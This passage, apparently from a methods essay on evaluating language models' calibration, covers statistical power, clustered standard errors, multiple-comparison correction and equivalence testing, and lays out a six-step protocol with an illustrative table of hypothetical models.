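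On Qin and Andriushchenko's 1,000 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's coverage was 2.7 points higher than Grok 4's. A paired test on that many questions would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size only if the two models disagreed on no more than about 9% of them. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 was 0.7 points. If those models disagreed on 15% of questions, the test would need about 24,000 questions to have the same chance of detecting a true gap that small.

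All these calculations assume that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. The strategy game supplied about 330 questions at each horizon, but they came from only 11 games, with 30 questions per game. If results from the same game had a correlation of just 0.1, the 330 questions would contain as much information as about 85 independent ones, and the true standard error would be about twice the usual estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that account for both pairing and this kind of clustering. The problem seems to be common, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40–60% too small. If a study asks each question several times or in several wordings, the analyst should resample whole questions rather than single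 answers.

Comparing every pair of models creates many chances for a false positive. With eleven models, there are 55 pairs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these comparisons, can apply Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/55, or about 0.0009. Choosing a few comparisons in advance makes this threshold much less strict.

Showing that coverage stays the same requires a different test, because a small study will usually fail to find a difference whether or not one exists. The study of disposition drift sets in advance the largest difference that would count as negligible, then tests whether the true difference is smaller. If that limit is 3 points in either direction and the two models disagree on 15% of questions, about 1,400 questions would give an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when their coverage is truly equal.

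### A protocol

The following test would combine these designs at a moderate cost:

1. Choose one family of open models with at least five sizes, and include base versions if they are available. Add a panel of models from several companies, ranked by a capability index, to check whether the result holds more widely.
2. Write 2,000 numerical questions on several subjects and at several levels of difficulty, without looking at any model's answers. Use outcomes from after the models' training ended or statistics that nobody has published. Set aside a random 500 for recalibration.
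3. State the unit in every question, and make clear that the interval should reflect all the model's uncertainty about the true value, not just sampling error. Ask for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, with the same reasoning settings for every model that supports them.
4. On the questions that all the models answered, report the typical error, the average error with its sign, the width, the coverage of the 50% and 90% intervals, and the misses on each side. Report missing answers and errors of a factor of ten or more separately.
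5. Swap centres and widths between neighbouring sizes. Then find the factor that brings each model's intervals to 90% coverage on the 500 questions, and compare the corrected widths and the CRPS on the other 1,500.
6. Test each difference on paired questions, resampling whole clusters, and treat coverage as unchanged only if the difference is within 3 points.

The tower models show what each explanation predicts. In every row the small model has 59% coverage, its intervals need to be twice as wide, and its corrected intervals are 66 metres wide.

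| What changes in the large model | Its coverage | Its centres, small model's widths | Small model's centres, its widths | Widening it needs | Its width at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy improves, widths stay the same | 90% | 90% | 59% | 1 time | 33 m |
| Calibration improves, with narrower intervals | 81% | 90% | 49% | 1.25 times | 33 m |
| Only accuracy and sharpness improve | 59% | 90% | 32% | 2 times | 33 m |
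| Overconfidence grows | 38% | 90% | 19% | 3.3 times | 33 m |
| Intervals widen, accuracy stays the same | 81% | 59% | 81% | 1.25 times | 66 m |

The second and last rows have the same coverage and need the same widening, so a study that measured only calibration would give the same result for both. The swap and the corrected width both distinguish them. The first four rows have the same corrected width, so only the coverage, the widening factor and the second swap show what happened to the model's stated uncertainty. Real results will probably fall between rows and may differ by subject, so the analyst should fill in the table for each subject before averaging.
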